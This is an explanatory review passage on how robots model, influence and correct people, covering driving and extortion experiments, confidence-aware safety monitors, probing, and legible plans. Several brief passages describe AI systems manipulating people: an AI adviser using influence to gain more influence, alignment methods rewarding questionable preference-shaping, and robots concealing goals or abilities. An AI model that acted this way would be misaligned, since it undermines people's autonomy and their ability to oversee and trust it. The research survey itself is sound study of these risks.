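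The transparent car was also the one that gave way, so the participants' ratings do not show whether they were responding to its predictability or its politeness. The team tried to separate the two by simulating an openly assertive car, which held the driver back no better than the accommodating one. But they had programmed the simulated driver to turn aggressive after being sure of the car's behaviour for a while, whatever that behaviour was, so the result may reflect this assumption more than how real drivers behave.

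### Should a robot's influence last?

Sagheb and colleagues argue that robots will inevitably influence the people around them, so designers should regulate that influence. For example, a car that keeps merging in front of people could unintentionally make them more aggressive. This is a good reason to model how people adapt, but it doesn't show that the robot should keep its influence. The paper defines influence as behaviour that changes what the person does and increases the robot's reward, so the person's interests count only if the designer includes them in that reward.

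A critic could answer that adaptation protects people from robots whose aims differ from theirs. A driver who keeps losing out to a car can learn to resist it without knowing what the car is designed to do. A robot that anticipates this learning, or keeps the driver too uncertain to learn, weakens that protection. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) expresses this worry in a mathematical model where people rely on an AI adviser more as they use it, so the adviser can use its current influence to gain more influence later.

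Experiments with a simple game suggest that people do defend themselves in this way. In each round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns a player more in a single round, but both players earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) paired 60 people with computer programs for 60 rounds, without telling them their opponent was one. Some programs were extortionate, meaning that a person earned the most by always cooperating, but the program then earned even more. The others were generous and let the person earn at least as much as the program.

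People cooperated 34% of the time with the extortionate programs and 68% of the time with the generous ones. Refusing to cooperate with the extortionate programs lowered people's own earnings, but it lowered the programs' earnings more. The generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones.

The defence has limits. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) repeated the experiment with 256 students, varying the number of rounds and whether people knew that their opponent was a computer. Extortion beat generosity only when people knew this and played 500 rounds. In that condition, extortion earned 2.94 points per round, compared with 2.26 for generosity, and people's cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. The owner of a household robot also knows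 that it is a machine and deals with it for a long time, so they might give in to extortion too. But the result may not carry over, because a robot is a much less abstract opponent and its owner can switch it off.

People can also adapt in ways that are unfair to the robot and to anyone riding in it. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) had online participants share a one-lane bridge with a simulated self-driving car for 20 rounds. The car that started closer to the bridge had the right of way, but participants earned more by crossing quickly. In one group of 18, the self-driving car always backed off to avoid a collision. Sixteen participants took advantage of this, all of them more than once.

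In the other group, the car punished bullying in the next round by blocking the bridge until the participant could earn no more than 2 of a possible 13 cents. If the participant then respected the right of way, the car went back to cooperating. Of the 31 people in this group who bullied the car, 14 stopped after the first time. In this group, 73% described their own driving as fair, compared with 32% in the group with the cautious car. Most people in both groups considered the car's behaviour fair.

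This car influenced people by being predictable. It sounded its horn when someone bullied it and throughout the punishment, and Cooper and colleagues noticed that people did not understand its behaviour without the horn. They did not test how much of the effect came from the horn rather than the lost money. Still, the experiment weakens the case for keeping drivers uncertain, because a robot can also discourage exploitation with a rule that people can understand and judge.

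InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* quotes a driver who goes ahead of Waymo's driverless cars out of turn because she knows they will stop. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reports that Waymo has tried to make its cars "confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. One pedestrian said he was startled when a Waymo accelerated as soon as he had passed in front of it. These individual accounts cannot show how drivers in general have adapted.

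Lasting influence can also help the person directly. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, built a robot arm that plans around how people learn to teach them to control it. The arm tended to drift in one direction, and at first it exaggerated the drift so that people would notice and correct for it. Ten participants controlled the arm significantly better with this teaching than without it. The robot's reward favoured giving people an accurate understanding of the arm, so they had no reason to resist its influence. But the participants did not notice that they had improved, so people may be poor judges of whether a robot's influence has helped them.

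Those impressions are even harder to rely on when a robot changes what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this with a reward function that can change during the interaction, so a person may come to approve of an outcome they would have judged bad before. Existing alignment methods can then reward AI systems for influencing people in questionable ways. For example, a driver who has come to prefer giving way might approve of a car they would once have objected to.

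## How can a robot detect and correct a wrong model of a person?

A robot can discover that its model of a person is wrong before it knows the right one, because a wrong model often predicts things that don't happen. The merging car in the previous section expected drivers to slow down, but after a few encounters they sped up instead. A robot that compares its predictions with what people do can treat such a mismatch as evidence about the model as well as about the person.

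### Lowering confidence after a surprise

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to a small drone that has to cross a room where someone is walking. The drone assumes that the person is heading straight for a known destination, and uses the exponential rule to calculate how likely each step is. The paper reinterprets β, the rule's measure of how reliably people choose, as the robot's confidence in its own model. To avoid a collision, the robot doesn't need to know whether someone who keeps making what look like poor choices is careless or has a destination missing from its model.

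The drone considers about ten values of β and updates their probabilities after every step. In an invented example with only two values, the person can step straight ahead, left or right. To someone heading for the door, a sidestep is worth 1 point less than a step ahead.

| | Straight ahead | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 3 (the model fits well) | 91% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| β = 0.1 (the model hardly fits) | 36% | 32% | 32% |

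The drone starts out 80% sure that β is 3. Then the person steps left, and Bayes' rule gives

P(β = 3) = (0.8 × 0.045) / (0.8 × 0.045 + 0.2 × 0.32) ≈ 0.36

The predicted chance that the next step will also be to the left rises from 10% to 22%. If the person steps left again, the drone's confidence drops to 7% and the predicted chance of another left step rises to 30%. A drone that may fly only where the chance of meeting the person is below 15% could have passed on the left at first, but now has to keep further away. (The real system used a limit of 1%.) Steps straight ahead restore the drone's confidence, but it takes about two to make up for one sidestep. Fisac and colleagues also give older observations less weight, so the drone can adjust when a person's behaviour changes.

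Researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone that adjusted its confidence in its model of the person. They also tested one drone whose confidence was always high and another whose confidence was always low. All three did about equally well when people walked straight to a known destination. When people walked around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance and reached its destination sooner than the other two, which came closer to the person. When people headed for a destination that wasn't on the drone's list, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster.

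The low-confidence drone came surprisingly close to people near the spill. One possible reason is that a person who picks each step at random doesn't get far. After nine steps they are typically about three steps from where they started, while someone walking in a straight line is nine steps away. A low β may therefore describe someone who wanders around one spot better than it describes someone who might do anything.

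*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a safety monitor for cars, a program that takes over from the planner when a collision is imminent. Such monitors usually guard against every movement the other car could physically make, so they intervene too often for the robot to make progress. This one ignores movements that are very unlikely under its model of the other driver. The model treats the driver as either a leader, who expects the robot to adapt, or a follower, who adapts to the robot. The monitor estimates the driver's role together with β. When the model predicts the driver poorly, β is low and all movements become about equally likely, so the monitor guards against every one of them.

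In a simulated roundabout, the two monitors overrode the planner at these rates:

| Simulated driver | Usual monitor | Confidence-aware monitor |
|---|---|---|
| behaves as the model predicts | 23.3 | 4.7 |
| behaves that way with some mistakes | 29.8 | 7.3 |
| is distracted and never reacts | 42.1 | 41.7 |

No collisions occurred with either monitor. When Tian and colleagues removed the confidence estimate, so that the monitor always relied fully on its model, the car hit the distracted driver in 25% of runs.

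They also kept the confidence estimate but replaced the model with one in which drivers ignore the robot. There were no collisions, but the override rate was 24.7 even with a driver willing to make room. The monitor classed making room as irrational, so its confidence stayed low. A confidence estimate can keep a robot with a poor model safe, but the robot needs a better model to be efficient.

These methods have become much faster. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) run thousands of simulated futures in parallel on a graphics processor and can update the prediction for one person about 125 times a second. Their robot drove around a room with up to five people, averaging 0.7 metres per second in one experiment. Earlier demonstrations used slow robots and at most two people.

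Despite the speed, Lu and colleagues still saw near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to people not fitting the model. Around several people, the robot also became too cautious because the predictions filled most of the free space, so the team changed the predictions to exclude sudden fast movement by anyone standing still. People also often adjusted their walking to the robot, which its model did not include.

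### Testing several models against each other

Keeping a distance is little help to a car that needs to change lanes. It has to find out whether the driver beside it will let it in, and it may learn very little by watching, because attentive and distracted drivers look much the same on an open road. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, have the car do something that the two would react to differently. The car keeps a model of each kind of driver and plans with the objective

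reduction in the entropy of the robot's belief + λ × task reward

This car earns a bonus for reducing its uncertainty about people, unlike the unpredictable drone in the previous section, which earned one for keeping people unsure about it. The task reward includes a penalty for collisions.

Suppose the car thinks the driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted. If it stays in its lane, both kinds of driver keep their speed and it learns nothing. If it edges towards the driver's lane, it expects these reactions (the numbers are invented):

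| | Brakes | Keeps speed | Speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive driver | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Distracted driver | 10% | 80% | 10% |

If the driver brakes, the car's probability that they are attentive rises to 89%. If they keep their speed, its probability that they are distracted rises to 84%. Averaged over all three reactions, edging over reduces the entropy of the car's estimate from 1 bit to about 0.59 bits.

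Sadigh and colleagues tested their planner with eight people in a driving simulator, who either paid attention to the road or played a game on a phone. The car nudged into the driver's lane, braked in front of them, and crept forward at a junction, though nobody had programmed these manoeuvres. It identified the driver's state significantly more accurately than a car that only watched. When the driver was distracted, the car moved back into its own lane, braked less, or backed up to make room.

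The probes are most dangerous with the inattentive drivers they are meant to detect, since someone looking at a phone may not react in time. A probe may also make a defensive driver more aggressive, as Sadigh and colleagues note, but their method assumes that the driver's state stays fixed. The researchers did not ask people how they felt about being tested.

Later projects have addressed some of these problems. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) limits the risk a car may take while probing. In its merging example, the car can't initially tell whether another driver is aggressive, neutral or cooperative, but classifies them as cooperative after observing their reactions. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) allows for people who switch goals partway through a task. Its method outperformed the alternatives tested when simulated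 people switched goals at random, but the only person who tried it on a real robot was one of the researchers.

### When no candidate fits

Suppose the driver has been watching the car closely and speeds up to keep it out. Neither row of the table describes this driver, just as neither entry on the kitchen robot's list described Ana when she wanted tea. In the table, speeding up is twice as likely for a distracted driver as for an attentive one, so if the driver speeds up in response to two probes, the car wrongly assigns an 80% probability to the driver being distracted.

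Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that tracking uncertainty does not prevent this kind of mistake, because the robot only compares its candidate models with each other and never checks whether any of them is correct. The warning sign is behaviour that is unlikely under every candidate. Here, the car assigned only a 7.5% probability to the driver speeding up at the first probe.

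A simple precaution is to add a "none of these" candidate, under which all three reactions are equally likely. If it starts at 10% and the other two at 45% each, its probability rises to 33% after the driver speeds up once and 66% after they do so twice. When the list is already complete, the extra candidate makes the car slightly less confident in the correct model. After an attentive driver brakes, the car gives an 82% probability that they are attentive, compared with 89% without the extra candidate.

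Bobu and colleagues do something similar by estimating β together with the person's goal. In their example, someone pushes a robot arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table. The robot's list of things people might care about doesn't include distance to the table, so none of its candidate goals explains the push well, and β comes out low for all of them. The robot can then give the push less weight in what it learns, whereas a robot that didn't estimate β would adopt whichever wrong goal best explained the push.

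The check can also fail if some candidate explains the person's behaviour fairly well, because the robot will mistake the remaining difference for ordinary human error. This is more likely with a longer list, since a candidate will more often nearly fit. Bobu and colleagues think the robot would then need much more human input, varied enough that no single candidate could explain all of it.

### Correcting the person's picture of the robot

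Sometimes the person has the wrong model of the robot. They may think it has understood an instruction when it hasn't, or expect it to stop when it won't. To notice this, the robot needs a second-order theory of mind. The plate-carrying robot had one, but it calculated the person's beliefs from its own actions and never checked the result against what the person did.

Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, tested whether such a check is possible. Their online participants moved a marker across a grid, past a virtual robot that stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed spot or chased them. The experimenters told participants which kind of robot they were facing. A program then inferred from each person's moves which kind they seemed to have in mind.

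The method was right 45.2% of the time in data from 92 people, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of its errors confused the stationary robot with the one heading for a fixed spot, or the random robot with the chasing one. People can safely pass close to a robot that is stationary or heading for a fixed spot, but not to a random or chasing one, so their movements showed how dangerous they thought the robot was more clearly than what they thought it was doing. The method did not clearly help the program work out where people were going. All the participants had a correct idea of the robot, so the study couldn't show whether the method would detect a mistaken idea.

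Callaghan and colleagues studied mistaken beliefs using a card-sorting task in which people teach a virtual learner a rule. Suppose the rule is that red cards go in bin 1, blue in bin 2 and green in either. The cards also differ in shape, fill and number, so a red diamond in bin 1 could mean that red cards go there or that diamonds do. A teacher who knows the rule can easily forget that the learner has to rule out the second possibility.

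The learner keeps a belief about the rule and several models of the teacher. Each of these models contains an estimate of what the teacher thinks the learner believes, and some include two biases:

- The **representativeness heuristic** is the habit of judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles what you have in mind. It leads teachers to keep placing red and blue cards, which look like the rule, and to neglect cards that would rule out the alternatives.
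- **Confirmation bias** is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what you already believe. It leads teachers to expect the learner's comments to be about the rule they are teaching.

After every card, the learner gives more weight to the teacher models that predicted it. The learner comments when the teacher seems to misjudge what the learner knows, for instance when the learner is only 50% sure that colour matters but estimates that the teacher thinks it is 90% sure. One message begins "It seems like you want me to know the Class is Shape" and adds that the class could still be fill.

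Each of the 30 participants also taught two learners that could only report how sure they were of something. One gave an extra report whenever the second-order model would have commented on the teacher's assumption, and the other gave extra reports at random.

After two-part messages, teachers placed significantly more informative cards with the second-order learner than with either of the others. They also rated its feedback as more useful, at 3.62 on average compared with 3.14 for each of the others. Efficiency improved only marginally. Teachers tended to need fewer cards and to make fewer attempts to end the lesson too early, but they did not finish significantly faster. They were no more confident about what the learner knew, and many said the three learners seemed alike.

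Timing also mattered. After single statements, which had the same form for all three learners, people placed less informative cards with the learner that timed its statements at random than with the other two. This is some evidence that the model of the teacher, not just the wording, helped. But no learner used the "It seems like you want me to know" wording without the second-order model, so the study can't show how much of the benefit came from the wording. Callaghan and colleagues also acknowledge that the task was simple and that people have many more than two biases.

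A robot that corrects people's beliefs needs to explain its own reasoning accurately, because a fluent but inaccurate explanation would replace one false belief with another. Bauer and colleagues found that none of the eight studies they reviewed had checked whether a robot's explanations matched its actual reasoning. The robot's information about the world may also be wrong. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) compares the person's beliefs about the world and the robot's abilities with the robot's own records of what exists, where things are and what each action requires. If the person can see a mug that isn't in those records, the robot should add it instead of telling the person there is no mug.

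### Making the robot's goal easy to read

A robot can prevent some misunderstandings by moving in a way that makes its goal obvious. A plan is **legible** if someone watching can easily tell its goal from the other goals the robot might have. The shortest route often isn't legible, because it may lead past several possible destinations. Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, find legible plans with ordinary planning software:

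1. Generate up to 200 different plans that reach the goal.
2. Translate each plan into what the observer would see.
3. After each step, calculate how probable the true goal would seem to the observer.
4. Average these results over the plan, subtract a penalty for length, and choose the plan with the highest score.

For the third step, they assume that the observer expects the robot to be efficient. For each goal *g*, they compare the cheapest plan with the cheapest plan that includes everything the robot has done so far:

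*R* = cost of the cheapest plan for *g* / cost of the cheapest plan for *g* that includes the observed actions

P(*g* | observed actions) ∝ exp(*R* / τ)

The second line treats all the goals as equally likely at the start, and τ sets how strongly the observer favours efficient explanations. Suppose a robot is going to the kitchen, but the observer thinks it could be going to the office instead. While it follows a corridor on the shortest route to both, *R* is 1 for each, and the observer is undecided. If it takes a side passage that is just as quick to the kitchen but doubles the distance to the office, *R* for the office drops to 0.5. With τ at 0.2, the observer is 92% sure that it is going to the kitchen.

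Legibility usually comes at a price. The table gives averages over nine standard planning problems, relative to the shortest plan:

| Penalty for length | Legibility score | Plan length |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.54 times | 2.09 times |
| small (0.01) | 1.16 times | 1.36 times |
| large (0.1) | 1.01 times | 1.00 times |

Without a penalty, plans for moving around a campus scored 1.32 times as high and were 10% longer. Plans for stacking blocks scored 2.44 times as high but were more than six times as long. In problems like stacking blocks, the robot could raise its score by repeating actions that served no other purpose.

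A legible plan depends on a model of the observer, so it can fail for the same reasons as any other plan based on a human model. Persiani and Hellström argue that legibility requires a second-order theory of mind, because the robot has to predict what goal the observer will attribute to it. In their example, a robot searches a building full of toxic gas while a commander follows it on a map. The robot can detect obstacles that the map doesn't show, so it chooses a route that looks purposeful on a map without them, even though this takes it over rough ground. If it wrongly assumed that the commander could see the obstacles, it might go round one and appear to be heading for a different room.

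No people judged these plans, though Persiani and Hellström cite earlier experiments in which legible movements by a robot arm made working with it more fluent. The simulated observers knew as much as the robot or less, but none held a false belief, such as thinking that a blocked door was open. The same mathematics could also help a robot conceal its goal, much as the opaque robots concealed their abilities.

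A robot can use one action to both test a person and inform them. For example, a car that edges towards the next lane can observe how the driver there reacts, and it also signals that it intends to move over. *Pride and Prejudice* (2026) describes lane-change planning in which the car learns the other driver's preferences while communicating its own.

### Which errors each remedy catches

| Remedy | What it can catch or prevent | What it misses |
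|---|---|---|
| Estimating confidence | behaviour that the model considers unlikely, whatever the cause | what the person is really doing, and wrong models that predict well |
| Probing | a wrong choice among the candidates on the list | a person who fits none of them |
| Naming the person's assumption | a false belief about what the robot knows | beliefs and biases outside the robot's models of the person |
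| Legible plans | confusion about the robot's goal | an observer who sees or knows something different from what the robot assumes |

These remedies work best together. A robot that estimates its confidence while it probes can distinguish a reaction that clearly fits one of its candidate models from one that none of them predicted. If people change as they get used to the robot, the robot also needs a model of how they adapt, because lowering its confidence only makes it more cautious.

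A wrong model of a person is hardest to detect when it predicts their behaviour well. Ana kept going to the cupboard for tea, and the robot considered only coffee as her goal. It still predicted each trip, so its confidence would have stayed high. Similarly, an evaluator who always misreads a log with no output gives consistent ratings. A reward model can predict those ratings accurately while learning the wrong goal.

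To find such an error, the robot has to create a situation in which the wrong model and the correct one predict different behaviour. It could put the coffee on the table in front of Ana. If she walks past it to the cupboard, no belief about where the coffee is kept can explain why, so the robot has reason to doubt that she wants coffee. It could also ask her what she wants.
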